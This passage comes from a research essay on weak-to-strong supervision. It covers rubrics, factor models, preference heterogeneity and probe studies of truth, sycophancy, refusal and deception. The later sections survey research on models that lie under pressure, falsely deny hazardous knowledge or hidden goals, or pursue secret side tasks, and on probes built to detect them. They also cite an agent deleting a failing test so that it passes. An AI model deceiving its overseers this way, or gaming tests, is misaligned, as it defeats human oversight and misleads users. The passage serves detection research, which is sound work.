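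Putting the definition in the student's prompt can instead make the target more likely before training starts, as naming the sun would surely have done in the poem experiment. In the worked example, this initial advantage matters less as labels accumulate. With the original supervisor, if the student's starting lead were doubled from 5 to 10 nats, it would lose that lead after about 120 labels instead of about 60, and would still end up with the rival.

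### When a precise rubric replaces the concept

Developers often try to make a target definite with a rubric, a list of criteria that a rater or model judge checks one by one. A long written specification of how a model should behave serves the same purpose on a larger scale. But the criteria may be easier to apply than the concept because they describe something else. A rubric for honesty that checks only whether every statement is true would pass a sales pitch that misleads with true statements and fail a person who repeats a myth in good faith.

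This mistake can look good in the data. Suppose raters with a vague definition choose the right reply 80% of the time, and their errors are random. Following a new rubric correctly would give the right reply on only 85% of pairs, but raters apply it correctly 95% of the time.

| | Vague definition | Precise rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 90.5% |
| Labels that match the intended concept | 80% | 81.5% |
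| Accuracy of a student that averages out random errors | 100% | 85% |

Agreement rises sharply, and the labels become slightly more accurate. But most of their errors are now systematic, so a student with unlimited data learns the rubric and still gets 15% of pairs wrong. If the gold labels also came from the rubric, the student's measured accuracy would be 100%, and the problem would not show up in the PGR.

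The example favours the vague definition by assuming that its errors are random. Vague instructions also leave room for habits such as preferring long replies. If those habits led the student to the wrong answer on more than 15% of pairs, the rubric would be the better choice. The better choice therefore depends on the systematic errors of both, which agreement rates don't measure.

One response is that the rubric defines the concept. Guttman allowed that definitions are arbitrary and that the only formal requirement is clarity, so a developer is free to use "helpful" for whatever meets the criteria. Zhang, Gable and Rai note that defining concepts by their measures is usually criticized because the results may not generalize. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a researcher can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but anyone interested in the animal's need for food will also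 care how much energy it has used. Weak-to-strong training is meant for new situations, where such a definition is most likely to fail.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe a check that would apply to rubrics. If coaching raises children's scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the test is measuring intellectual functioning. If only the scores rise, its validity is poor. Training a model against a rubric is a form of coaching, so developers could ask experts who have never seen the rubric to judge the model's replies before and after training. If the rubric score rises but the experts see no improvement, the rubric probably measures something easier than the intended concept.

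The experts could be the ones who are wrong, as the teachers were about the child with an IQ of 135. But before trusting the rubric over the experts, a developer would need the kind of evidence that eventually led people to trust the thermometer over the hand. For example, users might complete more of their tasks with the replies that the rubric scores higher.

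## Whether a concept is one trait, several traits or a sum of parts

A developer can define helpfulness carefully and still not know whether it is one property of a reply or several. Weak labels about simple facts might draw out all of a strong model's honesty if honesty is a single trait inside the model, but if it is several traits, the labels might draw out honesty about facts without reducing flattery. If helpfulness is a weighted sum of other properties, a strong model that represents each of them perfectly still has to learn the weights.

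### One trait behind many ratings

The simplest model in factor analysis assumes that a single latent trait lies behind a whole set of ratings. For question *j* about a reply,

ratingⱼ = λⱼ × F + eⱼ

F is the reply's level of the trait. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the answers to question *j* depend on that trait, and eⱼ is error specific to the question. If F and the ratings all have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to F and to one another, then

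correlation between ratings *i* and *j* = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose raters score replies for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and the scores have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on a single trait. Accuracy and completeness then correlate at 0.72, clarity and tone correlate at 0.30, and the product of the two correlations is 0.216. The other two ways of pairing the scores give the same product. For example, pairing accuracy with clarity and completeness with tone gives 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.216. If accuracy and completeness instead correlated at 0.6, clarity and tone at 0.6, and every other pair at 0.1, the products would be 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01, and no single trait could explain the ratings because the products differ.

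A rubric often measures fewer traits than it has criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria, two of which correlated at 0.74. It infers that the rubric probably measures two or three latent factors, but leaves a formal factor analysis for later.

Even a perfect fit does not show what F is. Raters will also produce a single factor if their general impression influences every answer. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared scores on four criteria for text summaries, such as fluency and relevance. Experts distinguished the criteria far more clearly than crowd raters did, so a single factor in crowd ratings may come more from the raters than from the summaries.

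Item response theory applies the same idea to yes-or-no questions. In its standard two-parameter form,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the reply's level of the trait and *b* is the level at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The number *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the answer depends on the trait. If *a* is 2, moving from one unit below *b* to one unit above it raises the probability of "yes" from 12% to 88%. If *a* is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. The Bradley-Terry model has the same shape, with the other reply's score in place of *b* and a discrimination of 1 for every pair.

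*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this theory to AI judges. On conversation data, scores were modestly more reliable with a five-point scale than with a three-point one, and seven points brought no consistent further gain. But a question can reliably separate replies by the wrong trait. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), how factual people perceived a reply to be had almost no association with its informational density (a coefficient of 0.01) and a somewhat larger one with its length (0.09). Both effects are small, but they suggest that "Is this factual?" partly measures length.

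### Whether helpfulness causes its parts or consists of them

Factor models treat a construct as reflective, meaning that it causes its indicators. Anxiety makes people worry and sleep badly, so the two symptoms tend to occur together, and a questionnaire can drop one question about sleep without measuring something else. A formative construct consists of its indicators. Socioeconomic status is a common example, with income, education and occupation as its parts. A pay rise increases a person's status without giving them a degree. The parts of a formative construct need not correlate at all, and leaving one out changes the construct. Its simplest form is a weighted sum,

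C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where each *z* is a part and each *w* its weight.

"Overall helpfulness" looks formative, meaning that qualities such as correctness and completeness make it up rather than result from it. Correcting an error in a recipe makes the reply more helpful, and so does adding a missing step, but neither change brings about the other. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models preferences this way, as quality dimensions with weights that depend on the prompt and the two replies. Tone, for example, might matter much more in a reply to someone who is grieving than in one about a spreadsheet formula.

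The parts of helpfulness correlate, often strongly, but this doesn't make helpfulness a single trait. Some of the correlation comes from the writer. Capable writers tend to be accurate, clear and complete at once, but a single reply can still be accurate and unclear. The rater can also produce correlation. In HelpSteer2, the correctness scores closely followed the helpfulness scores, although, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points out, the instructions for correctness ask for a fact check. Ratings can therefore reflect a single impression even if the quality being rated is a sum of parts.

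A better objection is that helpfulness is a single outcome, the reply's real effect on the user's goal. Accuracy and clarity would then be causes of helpfulness, and their weights would be facts about users that a knowledgeable model could work out. That may be true when a user asks for a recipe. It is less plausible for datasets in which raters give one overall verdict under a company's guidelines, because someone had to decide how much warmth should count against candour. The formative reading seems essentially right for those datasets. A model may be able to work out some of the weights, but it won't necessarily learn the ones particular to a company from pretraining.

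### Recovering the weights

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) works through a case with two parts, such as truthfulness and instruction-following:

reward = α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × instruction-following

A learner that measures both parts perfectly still has to recover the weight α. Suppose the true α is 0.8, the learner uses 0.2, and the differences between replies follow a normal distribution with equal variance on each part. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the learner picks the wrong reply in 34% of comparisons. If their correlation is 0.8, it picks the wrong reply in 13%. Wrong weights cause fewer errors when good qualities occur together, but the learner then also has fewer comparisons from which it could detect that its weights are wrong.

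A weak supervisor can distort the weights of the parts even if it perceives each part without bias. Suppose accuracy and format count equally and are unrelated, and the supervisor judges format perfectly but accuracy with a reliability of 0.25. To predict the gold labels as well as possible, it should multiply its noisy impressions of accuracy by 0.25, so its labels depend on accuracy and format in a ratio of one to four. A student that judges both parts perfectly can average out the noise, but it still learns the one-to-four ratio. The table gives the results for unlimited weak labels and error-free gold labels.

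| Target | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Accuracy and format equally | 79.0% | 82.8% | 100% | 0.18 |

Random error about one part becomes systematic error about the sum. The supervisor is more accurate on the combined target, yet the student recovers much less of the gap. The example is idealized, and the weak-to-strong studies of preferences did not report how heavily their models weighted each part. But it shows how preferences could have a low PGR even if the student represents every part well. Researchers could test this by scoring replies separately for each part, then comparing how strongly the gold labels and the weak labels depend on each score.

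### Two groups with opposite tastes

The weights can also differ between people. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the shorter of two replies and 40% always prefer the longer. Every rater is perfectly consistent, but two raters drawn at random agree only when they belong to the same group:

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

If the replies appear in random order, kappa is 0.04, even though each group applies a clear rule without error. A kappa that low would normally be a sign of careless raters or a vague question.

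Suppose 60% of labellers choose the shorter reply and 40% choose the longer one. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained without labeller identities would score the shorter reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap from a single group of people who all slightly preferred short replies. Reinforcement learning on this score would then favour short replies for everyone, including the 40% who dislike them.

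Like random noise in the test labels, the mixture makes PGR harder to measure. If the supervisor identifies the shorter reply 90% of the time and the ceiling model always does, their measured scores differ by only two points.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a standard reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

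The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose people rank a concise reply, a detailed one and a rambling one. The 60% who like brevity rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the detailed reply first, the rambling one second and the concise one last.

| Reply | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 60% (detailed) | 60% (rambling) | 60% |
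| Detailed | 40% (concise) | 100% (rambling) | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% (concise) | 0% (detailed) | 20% |

The reward model ranks the detailed reply first, although 60% of people prefer the concise one. Without the rambling reply in the data, the model would rank the concise one first. Its ranking of two replies therefore depends on which other replies the developer happened to collect.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. A reward model trained on all the users' choices ranks this information low, even though it is only a small nuisance to the majority and is very valuable to the minority. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone.

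The researchers used Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
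| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each reply instead of one number. From this they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the reply accounts for. In one version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict between the two without any information about it. In another version, ranking replies by the low end of their distributions cut the preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. However, they count momentary lapses as hidden context, so a low r² does not establish that raters have different tastes.

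### Shared parts and personal weights

A separate reward model for every person would avoid the mixture, but it needs a lot of data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a model trained on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance. Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, shares most of the work between users. It learns a small set of basic reward functions for everyone and a few weights for each person:

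reward for person *u* = w₁(u) × R₁ + w₂(u) × R₂ + …

In the 60/40 example, one basic function for brevity would be enough, with a positive weight for one group and a negative weight for the other. A new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to fit the weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) also separates the preferences users share from those on which they differ, so researchers can examine each separately.

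These methods require the developer to record who gave each label, and they don't settle what a single assistant should do when it must serve everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against pooling and treats disagreement as information about the structure of preferences. Methods that split preferences into parts are attractive for weak supervision because a strong model might supply the shared parts while the labels supply only a few weights. But a weak supervisor that cannot perceive one of the parts would still get that part's weight wrong.

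### Factors in preference data

Researchers can also look for the parts without naming them beforehand. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) breaks preference data into several components, each of which works as a reward function. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and the researcher has to interpret them afterwards. One of these directions might correspond to accuracy, length, or a blend with no ordinary name.

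A list of named dimensions may be incomplete. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examined a reward model trained on 400,000 preferences and measured how close the model's representation of each reply was to the centre of each named dimension. Some replies were far from every centre, so the model may have scored them on some other basis.

The number of factors also depends on choices the analyst makes. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) analysed ratings of AI-written feedback for students, with 200 examples rated by people and 2,000 by a language model. One standard rule gave different numbers of factors for the two sets. The study used five for both, because four merged traits that seemed distinct and six split up the structure of the model's ratings. The choice of questions also matters, because a survey with ten questions about formatting and one about accuracy will produce a formatting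 factor even if formatting matters little to users.

A model's scores also don't show how it represents the criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the internal features that Gemma 3 used for coherence overlapped most with those for relevance, but its coherence scores agreed most closely with its fluency scores. A factor analysis of the scores would have grouped the criteria differently from an analysis of the features.

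### How far one truth direction generalizes

Linear probes test more directly whether a model has one trait or several. If a probe trained on one kind of example also works on another, the two kinds share a direction. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

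In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind generalized well to the other four, so the model appears to represent the truth of "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "water boils at 100°C" in partly the same way.

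The same probes failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted the model's second answer as a lie if it had changed to match the user's. But a probe trained on all the kinds of examples together did about as well on each kind as a specialized probe, so there was a general direction that training on a single kind had not found.

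However, a model may change its answer because it trusts the supposed expert, in which case it would believe the new answer and a truth probe should not flag it. The separation between ordinary truth and sycophantic lying was also smaller in the base models. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in its chat version, which suggests that training a model as an assistant can increase the separation.

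A probe can also fail when the form of the sentence changes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was near 0. A match between city and country makes a statement true if it has no "not", but false if it is negated. A probe that detects this match therefore classifies the original statements correctly and gets the negated ones backwards. In the middle layers, the probes generalized well to negation.

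The probes generalized less well across difficulty than across topic. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. But a probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. This is discouraging for weak supervision, because the easy cases that people can label may not share a direction with cases too hard for them to label. A student might still generalize where a probe fails, because fine-tuning changes the model and probing does not.

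The format of the text also matters. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes generalized quite well to short conversations that ended in a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing request to think about truth and lies helped considerably.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the model's average activations when the behaviour was absent from its average activations when it was present.

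In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, where 0 means a right angle. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The researchers then steered the model by adding each direction to its activations while it answered. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0.

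This is good evidence that a developer can change one behaviour without changing the others. It is weaker evidence that the model has a separate trait for each. Suppose the model represents only whether it agrees with the user and whether its answer is true, on two axes at right angles. Then

sycophantic agreement = agreement − truth

genuine agreement = agreement + truth

If the truth signal is weak, as it might be in early layers, these two directions are nearly identical. If truth and agreement are equally strong, the directions are at right angles. Steering along one would also tend to leave the other behaviour unchanged, because the two signals would cancel out when the user is right. The same results therefore fit two descriptions. Factor analysts call this the problem of rotation, where the data can determine the plane in which the traits lie without determining the axes.

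The separation can also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in to a user's false claim with adopting a user's opinion. For each kind of sycophancy, they used 1,000 conversations in which the user pushed back against the model's first reply. Half of these conversations ended in sycophancy.

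| | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Sycophancy is close to one trait in Gemma and two in Llama, at least by these measures. No analysis of human ratings could have predicted both results. Baez and colleagues balanced the conversations for length and controlled for several other cues, but they warn that the datasets may still differ. If so, a probe might be detecting how the researchers built the examples.

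### Harmfulness and refusal

A model might refuse a harmful request because it represents the request as harmful or because the request resembles others it learned to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for cases where a request's harmfulness and the model's response don't match, such as harmful requests that the model accepts. The activations for these accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

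Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. That figure alone is weak evidence that the two are separate traits, since the directions come from different positions in the prompt. Even directions for the same concept can differ widely. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), different extraction methods produced directions that were far from parallel but classified prompts almost equally well.

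The steering test is more convincing. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to refuse.

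It is less clear whether harmfulness is one trait. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. But in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a single direction captured at least 95% of the variation among probes for different kinds of harm in all but one layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. A concept can therefore count as one trait or several, depending on whether researchers compare the angles between directions, the variation among them or the effects of steering.

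Because harmfulness and refusal are distinct concepts, weak labels for harmfulness could draw out refusal instead. If every harmful request in the training data ends in a refusal, the labels fit "the model would refuse this" just as well as "this is harmful". Requests that a model wrongly accepts or wrongly refuses would separate the two.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a broad behavioural trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. For each trait, they prompted each snapshot to continue text about a character with the trait and text about a character without it. They kept the coherent continuations that expressed the intended trait, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations.

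Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early snapshots could still steer the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. This supports the idea that assistant training elicits traits the model already acquired in pretraining. The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector's effect levelled off early, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

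Each trait also had several facets. Among the continuations used to build the evil vector, cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while harm done in the name of an ideal stayed rare. The researchers built the vector in three ways, from character descriptions, dialogue and narration. Each raised the evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but they brought out different facets. The examples therefore affected which version of the trait the researchers found, and the same could happen with weak labels.

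How a model represents a trait may also depend on the character it is playing. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* maps many personas inside several open models and identifies one direction associated with behaving like an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while models played different characters, and found that the vectors changed with the character. Probes and steering vectors may therefore work less well when a model drifts from its usual role. Weak labels collected only from ordinary assistant conversations could have the same limitation. Researchers could check this by testing the student in other roles.

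## What the account predicts for particular concepts

The evidence so far suggests four questions to ask about a target concept before training a strong student on weak labels.

1. Do raters agree about it? Agreement mainly concerns the quality of the labels. Low agreement predicts that a developer will need more labels and that PGR will be noisy, but it doesn't by itself predict a low PGR.
2. Is it clearly defined? If it isn't, two groups of raters may judge different things under the same name, and a student's success on one dataset may not carry over to the next.
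3. Is it one trait? If it is several, labels for one kind should do little for the others. If it is a weighted sum, the student will tend to give too little weight to the parts that the weak supervisor perceives badly.
4. Is it more salient to the student than its rivals? Salience concerns the model. A student that already favours the target should correct many of the supervisor's mistakes, while one that favours a rival will tend to learn the rival wherever the supervisor's errors point that way.

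Adding up the answers would not give a useful score, because a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. Even if raters agreed perfectly about a clear concept, a student could still learn a rival concept from their labels. Salience also varies between models, so each profile is specific to both a concept and a student.

In the table, M marks an entry that rests at least partly on measurement, and A marks one that rests on argument. All the predictions rest on argument. Medium confidence means that several measurements support the same conclusion, and low confidence means that the evidence is limited or indirect. No prediction is rated high confidence, because nobody has tested these profiles with weak labels under controlled conditions.

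| Target | Do raters agree? | Is it clear? | Is it one trait? | More salient than its rivals? | Predicted result of weak labels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical correctness | Yes, after checking (A) | Yes (A) | Less so as difficulty rises (M) | Usually, if the student can solve the problem (M) | High recovery within the student's ability | Medium |
| Factual truth | Moderately (M) | Yes for accuracy, no for "honesty" (A) | Largely, across topics (M) | Not over political stance (M) | High for neutral facts, low for politically loaded ones | Medium |
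| Toxicity | Moderately (M) | Partly (A) | Probably several (A) | Yes, over sexual explicitness (M) | High, but labels for related concepts may elicit it too | Medium |
| Helpfulness | On roughly 60–80% of pairs (M) | No (A) | No, a weighted sum (A) | A rough version is (M) | A quick early gain, then poor recovery of the raters' own weights | Medium |
| Sycophancy | Probably, on giving in to errors (A) | Only after dividing it into kinds (A) | Depends on the model (M) | Plain agreement is a strong rival (M) | Moderate for one kind, with uneven transfer | Low |
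| Deception | Yes, with narrow rubrics (M) | No, because of intent (A) | No (M) | Not reliably over wording (M) | Low for intent, higher for known falsehoods | Medium |
| Following the user's intent | Depends on the request (A) | Partly (A) | Unknown | Not over typical-looking text (M) | High for blatant departures, low for subtle ones | Low |
| Moral or political claims | More within groups than between them (A) | Often not (A) | Several, if groups differ (A) | Stance is a strong rival (M) | Confident answers that favour one side | Medium |

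### Correctness, toxicity, helpfulness and intent

Mathematical correctness should be the easiest concept to elicit. A model that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained on its own labels judged school maths almost as well as one trained on gold labels. The weak-to-strong results are more mixed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' automated researchers recovered nearly all of the performance gap on maths, but most hand-tuned methods did poorly. Correctness is probably easy to elicit only on problems the student can solve, because on other problems it represents nothing that would contradict a wrong label.

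Facts should behave similarly as long as no strong rival concept is present. Probes for truth transfer well between topics, which suggests that labels on geography could help with chemistry. But Canavan and colleagues found that political stance usually displaced accuracy, even when they prompted the model for accuracy. A supervisor with a political lean would therefore do much more damage than one that makes as many random mistakes.

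Toxicity shows that a model can learn a concept on which people agree only moderately. *HUME* (2025) compares people with text-embedding models. Two annotators agreed on 77.8% of its 45 toxicity items (kappa 0.55). Measured against the benchmark's labels, human accuracy was 73.3% and the best model's was 86.7%. The only weak-to-strong evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, whose student recovered about 63% of the gap, but they used very small models and an automated scorer. Because toxicity is so salient, labels meant to convey a related concept, such as sexual explicitness, could elicit toxicity instead.

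For helpfulness, the account predicts that a few labels will elicit the rough concept that base models already have, and that the student will then depend on the supervisor for the finer points. This would fit the wide range of published results, from a PGR of about 10% on the ChatGPT comparisons to 99% on one public dataset. The account also implies that PGR should be higher on pairs in which one reply is plainly better than on pairs in which one reply is warmer and the other is shorter, which researchers could check with existing data.

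The main concept a student could learn in place of sycophancy is agreement with the user. If every labelled conversation contains a user who is wrong, "this reply is sycophantic" and "this reply agrees with the user" fit the labels equally well, and the student may learn to object to users who are right. How well training transfers between kinds of sycophancy should depend on the model. Baez and colleagues found that giving in on facts and giving in on opinions were nearly one trait in Gemma and much more separate in Llama. Weak labels about facts should therefore reduce opinion sycophancy more in Gemma than in Llama. Two fine-tuning runs could start to test this prediction.

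The best evidence on the user's intent comes from agents with secret instructions to complete a second task as well as the user's. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked the agent after each step whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and probed its activations as it answered. The probes separated steps towards the hidden task from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987. But a secret instruction makes the departure from the user's intent unusually obvious. It is subtler when an agent is asked to make a failing test pass and deletes the test, because it has done what the user literally asked, though the user probably wanted working code. Such cases may be much harder, since *Generalization Analogies* found that reward models performed at chance on tests that separated following instructions from rival concepts.

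### Deception

Deception is harder to label than any of these because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They give three reasons to think that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

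The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model that developers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell whether the behaviour is a reflex, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with the other party's beliefs, so one transcript is rarely enough to label it.

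The model may also be playing a part rather than deceiving anyone, like an actor who speaks false lines on stage. In one test scenario, a secret agent has to reassure the US president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

A prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere mistake.

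Raters can still agree about deception if the rubric gives them something visible to judge. Two researchers who labelled software tasks for *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) initially agreed on 92% of responses for one type of deception and 90% for another. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception in a game as a mismatch between the move a model announces and the move it makes. Raters only have to identify the announced move, and a human and an AI rater reached a kappa of 0.898. Three annotators who classified an agent's overall behaviour for *Four Bridges* (2026) reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 on 24 games. In *DECOR* (2026), two experts agreed almost perfectly in most domains, but their kappa for responses about education was 0.554.

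None of these figures shows that the labels capture intent. Pairs of AI judges in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) had kappas between 0.39 and 0.80, but the paper acknowledges that its responses have no ground-truth deception labels. Raters could agree completely that a message contradicts an action and still all be wrong about the reason for the contradiction.

Deception also seems to be several traits. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on the same simple facts after instructing the model to be honest or to deceive in a particular way, such as by concealment or evasion. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the probes were chosen by their test scores,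 which partly reflect luck. The largest gain, on lies that a model tells under pressure, is harder to attribute to luck. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these lies, worse than chance, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

Wording can compete strongly with the concept that labels are meant to pick out. In one part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, most of the examples are models claiming not to know the answers to hazardous questions that they can in fact answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of the 139 lies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were denials of this kind. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internals. They then compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." The directions they had extracted from deceptive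 role-play were no better at separating these lies from the honest answers than random directions can be.

A different direction worked better. It was the difference in activations between the same denial given after 60 questions the model could answer and after 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth. Labels can convey the difference between lying and not knowing only if the student has a usable representation of what it knows, and that seems to vary between models.

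Examples of honest behaviour alone are poor training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model had to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so labels from those conversations fit both. A probe trained on them had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, though it had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so a real monitor would face a harder problem. Weak labels for honesty would have the same ambiguity if people could label only situations that give a model no incentive to lie.

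The most promising response is to choose a clearer target. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, instead of deception. Their 163,016 training transcripts mostly contain falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the text, so anyone can check the label without knowing what the model believes. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. They then tested their probes on two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, though one had acquired it in training. With the models' reasoning removed, the best probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

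This is strong evidence that labels on easy, checkable cases can carry over to cases where the text gives no clue. But the labels were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak supervisor's labels would work as well. The narrower target also leaves out statements that mislead without being false, and Smith and colleagues note that an overseer still has to establish what a model believes and whether it is role-playing. They suggest that an overseer can recover some of what this target misses by asking the model about a suspicious action afterward and checking whether its answer is a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues used this method with their agents.

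### Moral and political claims

A claim such as "taxes on the rich should be higher" may have no correct label for a student to recover, and a model's confidence may not reveal this. In the test described earlier, on a 70-billion-parameter base Llama model, Canavan and colleagues found that methods without labels for the task itself gave answers that were about as decisive for typical liberal and conservative statements as for school maths.

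Their measure of relative confidence is the maths scores' share of the total variance. If M and P are the average squared distances of the maths and political scores from the overall mean, then

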